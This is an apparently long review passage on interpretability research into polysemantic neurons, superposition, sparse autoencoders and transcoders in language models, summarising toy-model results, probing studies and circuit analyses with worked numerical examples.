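Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which may be one reason GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored so low. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to a single concept monosemantic.

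Researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, in image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and credits a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues with helping to popularise the idea. One neuron in that article responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. By 2019, Xin and colleagues had reported polysemantic neurons in LSTMs.

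Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic is partly a matter of judgement. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which have a shared meaning, from one that responds to dice and poetry, but they admit that the distinction is still subjective.

### More concepts than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is that neurons are polysemantic because a model has too few of them to give each concept its own. A language model can predict text better if it recognises many names, phrases and topics, probably far more than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model represents concepts with these nearly perpendicular directions, each concept overlaps slightly with many others, and this interference causes errors.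 But two concepts interfere seriously only when both are present, and most concepts are absent from most tokens.

Researchers can observe polysemanticity in a single neuron, whereas superposition is a claim about a whole layer. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. But neurons can also respond to several concepts without superposition. For example, a layer with three neurons could represent three concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, and every neuron could then respond to all three.

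### A network with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore trained small networks on artificial data, for which they knew the list. The simplest network is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the strength of one concept, which they call a feature. The network squeezes n features into a shorter list h with m entries, then tries to recover them. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants, called biases, that training can adjust. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

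loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)², summed over all features and inputs

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. It could represent one more feature, but interference with the others would cancel the benefit. The ReLU changes this by setting negative interference to zero.

Suppose there are two equally important features, a single number to store them in, and no biases. The network can store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then the stored number is h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. With W = (1, 0) instead, the network always recovers the first feature and never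 the second.

If each feature is active independently with probability p, the average error is p/3 when the network drops the second feature and p²/3 when the two share. At p = 0.05, sharing makes the error 20 times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

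### The pentagon

We number the features from 1 to 5 around the pentagon and give each direction length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap W_i · W_j is cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81.

When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the ReLU removes the negative interference with features 3 and 4 but leaves 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes that too. The table shows what happens with different combinations of active features.

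| Active features | Wᵀh | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |
| All five | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The bias also lowers the correct value in the first row from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 alone gives almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

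No such adjustment helps when features 1 and 3 are both active. The output then contains feature 2, which is inactive, but not feature 1 or 3. When all five features are active, their directions cancel out.

These failures are rare if the features are rarely active. In one setting where Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged in a pentagon, each feature was active on 5% of inputs. About 20.4% of inputs then have exactly one active feature, and only 2.3% have more than one.

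In larger toy models, Elhage et al. (2022) found that the directions representing features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedrons and other regular shapes. They suspect that this geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model, but they are more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks.

### From directions to polysemantic neurons

The list h in this network has no privileged basis, so its individual entries mean little. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the middle layer, allowed features to be negative, and trained the network to calculate each feature's absolute value. One feature needs two neurons for this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features if no two shared a neuron.

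Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs. At frequencies in between, the network had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have their own.

Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and the other features would show up only at lower activations. This would explain why top-activating examples can be misleading.

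### What this would mean for the older methods

The pentagon also shows how superposition would affect the other methods. Suppose the two dimensions are neurons and feature 1 points along neuron A.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A ranking of neurons for feature 3 would put neuron A first, because its activation changes most when that feature is present. But its activation changes just as much for feature 4, and more for feature 1. Ablating neuron A would affect all five features, so even a correct ranking would not identify a neuron that responds only to feature 3.

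A linear probe does better, because it can use any direction. Suppose a probe for feature 1 projects each vector onto the feature's direction and classifies the feature as active if the result is above 0.5. It is right whenever only one feature is active, at full strength. It is wrong when features 2 and 5 are active together, which gives 0.62, and when features 1 and 3 are active together, which gives 0.19. Its accuracy on ordinary text could still be high, because such combinations are rare. Deleting the direction, as amnesic probing does, would also remove part of every other feature. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, most overlaps would be much smaller but far more numerous.

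Clustering has a different problem. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so a token on which features 1 and 3 are both active at 1 has the same vector as a token on which only feature 2 is active, at 0.62. Clustering must put the two tokens together, and no other method could separate them from the vectors alone.

PCA and ICA can return at most two directions here, but there are five features. If all five are equally common and independent, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA can't distinguish one direction from another. Sparse coding can return more directions than the space has dimensions, which is why Elhage and colleagues list it as one way to deal with superposition.

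They also found that their networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. If real models do the same, PCA might still work on a narrow selection of text, because the directions of the concepts in it may hardly overlap even if the layer as a whole is in superposition.

### Building a model with readable neurons

Another way to deal with superposition is to train models that have less of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this a few months before the toy models, on language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the nonlinearity in the MLP blocks with

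SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

This function multiplies each value by its softmax probability, so large values suppress small ones. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the one spread over all four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its length. A concept therefore has a stronger effect if a single neuron represents it.

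SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss in performance disappeared when SoLU was followed by layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard spread.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

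| Models | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is consistent, although a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU achieved about half of it. In the largest model, the difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could be chance.

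The extra normalisation may also have allowed superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a vector that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation can enlarge it again before the rest of the model uses it. To look for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Before the normalisation, most of the examples fitted this pattern. After it, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal, covered one neuron and wasn't blinded, but it suggests that the model kept some concepts by representing them with small activations.

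Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as moderate evidence for superposition, since the model improved once it could represent overlapping concepts again. But they had added the normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects could account for some of the improvement. They later became more pessimistic about the ratings, because a neuron can have a single meaning when strongly active and many meanings otherwise.

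### Sparse probes on seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in ordinary models instead. They probed the MLP activations of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts. Their probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron identifies the concept in the test data. If the probe needs several neurons, the concept may be spread over them.

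To choose the k neurons, the researchers first kept those whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept. For small k, they then used an algorithm that can find the provably best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained it on those, and repeated this, going from 256 neurons down to 1.

In the early layers, they probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. The probe had to distinguish "social security" from "social" followed by a different word and from "security" preceded by a different word. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

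But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to a phrase beginning "International Coven". On a still larger corpus, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 would have missed nearly everything else it responded to.

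Adding the activations of several such neurons solves much of the problem. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but those other things were mostly different for each neuron. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other word pair the researchers observed. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at a given token. This avoids the case in which the pentagon fails, where two features are active at once.

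Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of superposition in the weights. A neuron that responds to many phrases should have large input weights, to respond sharply to each, and a large negative bias, to remove interference. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to have a single meaning. They responded to the general context, such as French text, US patents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Ablating a context neuron made predictions worse in its own context and hardly affected others. Ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, against 12,000 in the smallest, so one neuron may matter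 less there.

Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something very rare. A high test score can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the full text. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

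### Does this show superposition?

A concept that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could have separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of them. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the neurons is active for any given athlete. A concept composed of several simpler ones is harder to rule out. "Living female soccer player" might need three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer, without any of them being polysemantic.

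The neurons for "social security" are harder to explain as a composition, because each responds to so many unrelated phrases. But there might be no more concepts than neurons, with the concepts lying along directions other than those of single neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the best neurons with the best random directions in the same layers, and the neurons were better at identifying compound words. This suggests that MLP neurons are meaningful units even when they are polysemantic. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that random directions did as well as neurons in BERT. However, their neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, where one would expect this result.

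Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more concepts than neurons, since GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (5 million). This is plausible, but nobody counted the concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about polysemantic neurons in general. Establishing the stronger claim would require recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions, which a list of neuron labels doesn't do.

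### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

The same review describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance start with strong connections to the same neuron. Random noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then preserve this overlap. Such coincidences needn't be rare: if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron.

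If neurons are polysemantic by accident, better training might separate their concepts and make the model more readable without hurting its performance. If the model needs superposition to represent more concepts, separating them will hurt performance or require more neurons. The loss in performance from SoLU alone fits the second explanation, but both could be true of different neurons in the same model.

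The number of concepts a model fits into a layer can depend on training settings as well as on how many concepts are available. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, changed the degree of superposition.

Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word. If a neuron is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money, a test that labels the two senses separately will count it as polysemantic, although it may respond only to the word itself.

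*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses a looser measure. It takes the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class of text and measures how many of them the classes share. For positive and negative film reviews, the overlap is more than 60%, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. But both classes are film reviews in English, so many of the shared neurons may respond to the language or subject rather than to two opposite sentiments.

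### Concepts that aren't single directions

In the toy models, each concept has one direction and only its strength varies. This is a poor fit for days of the week, which come in a repeating order, or for temperature, which has many intermediate values.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They filled a sentence template with different days, ages, temperatures or colours and applied PCA to the activations in layer 19. The projected activations lay on curves or curved surfaces, with similar values close together. The days formed a cycle, and the colours varied by hue around a bowl-like surface.

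They then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model uses this part of its activations. Moving between two days doesn't show much about the shape, because moving between two unrelated directions could also change the probabilities smoothly. Moving between two temperatures or colours is more informative if the points in between produce the words for intermediate values.

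Their use of PCA fits the exception that Elhage and colleagues had described. The texts differed mainly in one concept, so the other concepts in the layer were unlikely to interfere. For the same reason, the results show how a layer represents a concept in a controlled setting, but not how to find that concept in ordinary text.

Curved concepts can still be in superposition. Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation vector is the sum of a few points, each from a different curve or surface, and that superposition occurs when these shapes together need more dimensions than the layer has. But curved concepts make a set of overlapping directions harder to interpret. Seven directions arranged in a circle could represent seven unrelated concepts that share two dimensions, or the seven days of the week. In the first case, a vector halfway between two neighbours would mean that both concepts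 are present. In the second, it could represent uncertainty between the two days.

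## How the methods compare with one another and with sparse autoencoders

The methods look for different units, and each leaves some choices to the researcher. In the table, "extra step" means the method only describes activations, so researchers have to change the activations afterwards to learn whether the model uses what they found.

| Method | Unit | Labels needed | Finds groups of neurons | Shows an effect on the output | Set by hand | Main limitation |
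|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a neuron's top examples | one neuron | no | no | extra step | number of examples | the pattern may not hold on other text |
| Ranking neurons with a linear classifier | list of neurons | yes | partly | extra step | strength of the penalties | with redundant neurons, many rankings are equally good |
| Probing the whole vector | direction or subspace | yes | yes | extra step | size of the probe | finds only concepts that someone defined beforehand |
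| Ablation and attribution | neuron or small set | no, but a prediction to explain | approximately | yes | cut-off for the scores | doesn't show what the neurons represent |
| Clustering representations | group of words in context | no | no, compares whole vectors | extra step | number of clusters | one cluster per occurrence |
| PCA, NMF and ICA | direction | no | yes | extra step | number of components | PCA and ICA find no more directions than there are neurons |
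| Sparse coding | direction | no | yes | extra step | dictionary size and sparsity | calculating the weights is slow |
| Automated description | sentence about a given unit | no | no | extra step | choice of test passages | a high score can hide mistakes |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | direction | no | yes | extra step | dictionary size and sparsity | rebuilds the activations imperfectly |

### Limitations that the older methods share

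Sajjad and colleagues end their survey with problems that affect the whole field, including the lack of a standard benchmark. Without an agreed list of which neurons represent which concepts, even studies of the same model are hard to compare. Researchers have tended to check each method with a closely related one, as they did with the neuron rankings.

Most methods also ignore how neurons interact. The elastic-net classifier weighs neurons together, but according to the survey, nobody had tested how well it handles groups of neurons. The survey suggests trying evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best sets of neurons found so far. Groups matter more in transformers than in older word vectors. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed two neurons of fastText to capture a grammatical attribute, but up to 35 neurons of BERT to do as well.

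The methods also differ in the concepts they find. Visualisation and corpus searches tend to find single neurons for narrow concepts, such as the suffix "less", while probes tend to find groups of neurons for broad classes, such as nouns. The survey's only advice for choosing a method is to consider the type of concept and whether labelled data exist.

The survey's other two criticisms are that researchers rely on concepts defined by people and seldom test causation. It does not settle whether every concept can be manipulated through neurons, or whether widely distributed concepts are harder to control. Translation experiments by Bau and colleagues suggest that such concepts are harder to control, since the team could change tense far more reliably than gender.

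SAEs overcome some of these problems because they find groups of neurons without labels and can return concepts that no linguist had defined. But they also have no set of correct answers to check their results against, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can tell in advance which concepts an SAE will find or miss. The directions an SAE finds also don't necessarily affect what the model does. Shu and colleagues describe work by Menon and colleagues in which SAE directions corresponded to parts of speech or depth in a syntax tree, but changing them frequently had no effect on the model's predictions.

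Estimates of how much computation it takes to train SAEs conflict. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of theirs in under an hour on one GPU and report using orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models took. Shu and colleagues state that training SAEs takes more computation than training the original model, because an SAE has more parameters than the layer it describes. That doesn't follow, because the computation also depends on the amount of training text. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which they use as an example, were trained on at most 16 billion tokens, while large language models now train on trillions. Still, a model's existing neurons require no additional training.

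### Shu and colleagues' history of the field

Shu and colleagues divide the history into three stages. From 2022 to 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic studied individual neurons and found that many respond to unrelated inputs. In late 2023, SAEs split the activations of small models into directions that each have a single meaning. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, where they found directions for "sycophantic praise" and for the idea that humans have flaws.

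Shu and colleagues say that studying neurons had significant limitations, which SAEs then addressed. The survey's three stages leave out most of the earlier search for directions, though its writers say they cover only the main milestones. Researchers had been using probes, ICA and sparse coding for years, and none of these methods required a neuron to have only one meaning. Shu and colleagues also credit both 2023 SAE papers to Anthropic, although Cunningham's team worked at EleutherAI and other organisations.

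Later in the survey, Shu and colleagues name the sparse word vectors of Faruqui and colleagues and of Subramanian and colleagues as forerunners of SAEs. They warn that researchers who ignore such work may rediscover old techniques and overlook well-known baselines. The choice of baseline greatly affects how SAEs compare with older methods.

### SAE directions against coordinates, PCA and ICA

The main early evidence for SAEs comes from automated description scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, and compared the directions they found with single coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. They scored 150 directions from each method using Bills and colleagues' procedure, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations from them.

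The SAE directions scored far higher in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later ones. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and SAEs were hardly better than the alternatives in layer 5, the last. Even the good scores were modest. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five directions in one layer-1 dictionary, without cherry-picking, and these scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. ICA may have been at a disadvantage, because the team ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors, and Liu and Han later found that the standard ICA algorithm often fails on transformer activations.

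The single coordinates scored no better than random directions, but this is expected in the residual stream and is little evidence about MLP neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to MLP activations, many SAE directions were easier to describe than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they were never active on any text in the corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many directions as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which would leave fewer usable directions than neurons.

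Dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has coordinates scored about as well as larger ones, so the high scores come from choosing better directions, not from having more directions than coordinates. An SAE still needs a large dictionary to account for more of the activations, but these scores alone are not evidence that it has undone superposition.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the directions. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on sentences like this and on versions with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". They then copied the weights of selected SAE directions from the second run into the first and measured how closely the first run's predictions then matched the second's.

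SAE directions required copying fewer weights and making smaller changes than PCA directions did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage appears to come from sparsity. But the comparison with earlier methods covered only PCA, which tends to mix concepts, and not neurons or ICA.

SAEs also lose information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. According to Shu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction errors can reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with 10% as much computation.

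### Classifying text with SAE directions

If SAE directions correspond to the model's concepts, a classifier that uses them should be able to learn from few or unreliable examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their main experiments used the last token's activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and public SAEs with up to a million directions.

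For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose average weights differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Probeless uses the same rule to rank neurons. They then trained an L1-penalized linear probe on the selected directions and compared it with methods that used the model's own activations, including ordinary linear probes, probes on PCA components and small neural networks.

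To test fairly whether SAE probes help, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method on validation data, keeps the best one and measures its accuracy on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, adding SAE probes to the other methods would have led the researcher to choose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and would have slightly lowered the average test result.

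SAE probes did not improve the average result either when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes when the test text differed in kind from the training text.

On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE direction separated the English examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The direction responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so its meaning was clear but narrower than the task required.

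### Replies from users of SAEs

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used the highest weight that each SAE direction reached on any token of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the weights on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated part of their test on 60 datasets using the highest weights, the share of datasets on which the SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

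But Bricken and colleagues had also taken the highest value of each coordinate for their baseline, which makes little sense if the coordinates are arbitrary. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better baseline:

score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), summed over all tokens t

Here x_t is a token's activation vector, v is the direction the probe learns for the concept, and the weights a_t = softmax(x_t · q) determine how much each token counts. The probe also learns q, so the relevant tokens don't have to be specified in advance. With this baseline included, the SAE probes performed best on only 8.7% of the datasets.

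SAEs might still be more useful for inspecting a dataset than for classifying it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE direction that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that annotators had labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset. They asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single SAE direction agreed with the majority more often than an ordinary probe did. An ordinary probe had also exposed such labelling mistakes, so the SAE was not needed to find the problem.

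In another dataset, SAE directions showed that text written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could have found this with an ordinary probe by looking at which tokens in a large corpus activated it most. They concede that SAEs have a practical advantage here, because public tools already describe many SAE directions, and that an SAE can separate several properties while a probe gives only one.

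They also cite three earlier studies in which SAEs did help, for example by removing a bias from a classifier, but each examined a single case. Two papers draw different conclusions from a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues on using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shu and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs do this with fewer side effects than existing techniques, while Kantamneni and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs are less effective than the alternatives.

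The results on the 113 datasets are strong evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of those concepts might help only a little, because a linear probe can learn many directions well enough without it.

### A grammar circuit made of neurons

The probes that did better than SAEs combine all the coordinates of a vector, so their success doesn't show that single neurons are useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether single neurons are useful units. (Sanjeev Arora, who studied word senses in 2016, is a different researcher.) In their review of earlier work, they write that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries, citing Kantamneni and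 colleagues and AxBench, another benchmark from 2025.

They looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, which Lakretz and colleagues had studied in LSTMs. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should give "have" a higher score than "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select the most important units and 40 other pairs to test them.

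To test a circuit C, they set all units outside it to their average activations and measured m, the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ means that every unit has its average activation. Suppose the difference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every unit averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If this leaves a difference of 1.4, the same formula gives 0.1. Arora and colleagues call this second figure completeness, and a perfect circuit would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

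About 200 MLP neurons, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. The true share may be smaller, because a neuron counts as two units if it is used at two positions in the sentence. SAE circuits needed to be about as large to score equally well.

### Why earlier neuron circuits were so large

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the activations before W_out. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because they have a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

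Suppose only one neuron matters for a task, its activation is 2, and its row of W_out is (1, −1, 0.5, 2). It then adds (2, −2, 1, 4) to the output. Preserving this signal takes one unit in a circuit made of activations and four in a circuit made of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron can affect all of them.

The other change was a better way to score neurons. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the neurons were scored with integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues had used for knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by a gradient. RelP calculates this gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats some factors as constants.

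For example, Llama's MLP uses the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so the function gives 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, more than the function's output. RelP treats 0.88 as a constant, so the gradient is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which equals the output. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. It improved results for SAEs too, but only slightly and only for those trained on MLP outputs.

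The result is strong evidence that neurons can form a small circuit, but not that each neuron has one meaning. Every test sentence follows one of four templates, and none contains Korean, so a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would still work well on these sentences.

Arora and colleagues therefore also studied the neurons in a less mechanical task. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that were important for this question, picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named capitals of other states.

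By changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. But they selected fewer than a tenth of the circuit's 257 neurons by hand, so most of the circuit remains unexplained. They acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

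### Transcoder directions that match single neurons

Researchers who trace circuits often replace MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Like an SAE, it uses only a few entries of a large dictionary at a time. Each entry reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output, as an MLP neuron does.

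Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how many of these entries are copies of neurons. Models such as Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is

a = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up)

so the neuron reads two directions at once. When its activation is strongly positive, it responds mainly to w_up + w_gate, and when it is strongly negative, to w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units. They counted a transcoder entry as a neuron feature if both its reading and its writing direction had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

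One study examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. But they were active more than ten times as often as other entries on average, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of activations in those layers. In early layers, their share was mostly close to zero.

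Neuron features account for over half of activations in many public transcoders, but this share depends on how the transcoder is trained, not just on the model. In a different type of transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations.

They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If an entry reflects something in the model, it should appear in both. With a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million entries, only about 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 units if each neuron is counted twice. The million-entry dictionary was roughly 50 times that size, but it had only slightly more matched entries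 than the layer has units.

Neuron features also matched the MLP's computation more closely than the transcoder's other features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder change in response to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 when the neuron features were removed.

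### What transcoders add

Some of the remaining entries represent concepts that no neuron isolates. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the kind of concept for which Gurnee and colleagues had found signs of superposition. Single neurons could classify these phrases very well, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder entries and almost none of the neurons. In an example about the colour red, three neurons each responded to several concepts, while transcoder entries that combined two to four neurons responded only to red.

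The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder entries, but the neurons were clearly harder to interpret once weaker activations were included.

In all eight models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, small sets of neurons did at least as well as transcoder entries on the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Transcoders predicted the MLP's output more accurately, but a simplified MLP that kept only its most active neurons came closer to the original model's next-word predictions. To do this, the simplified MLP needed an extra layer, which the researchers trained partly on the same measure, giving the simplified MLP an advantage.

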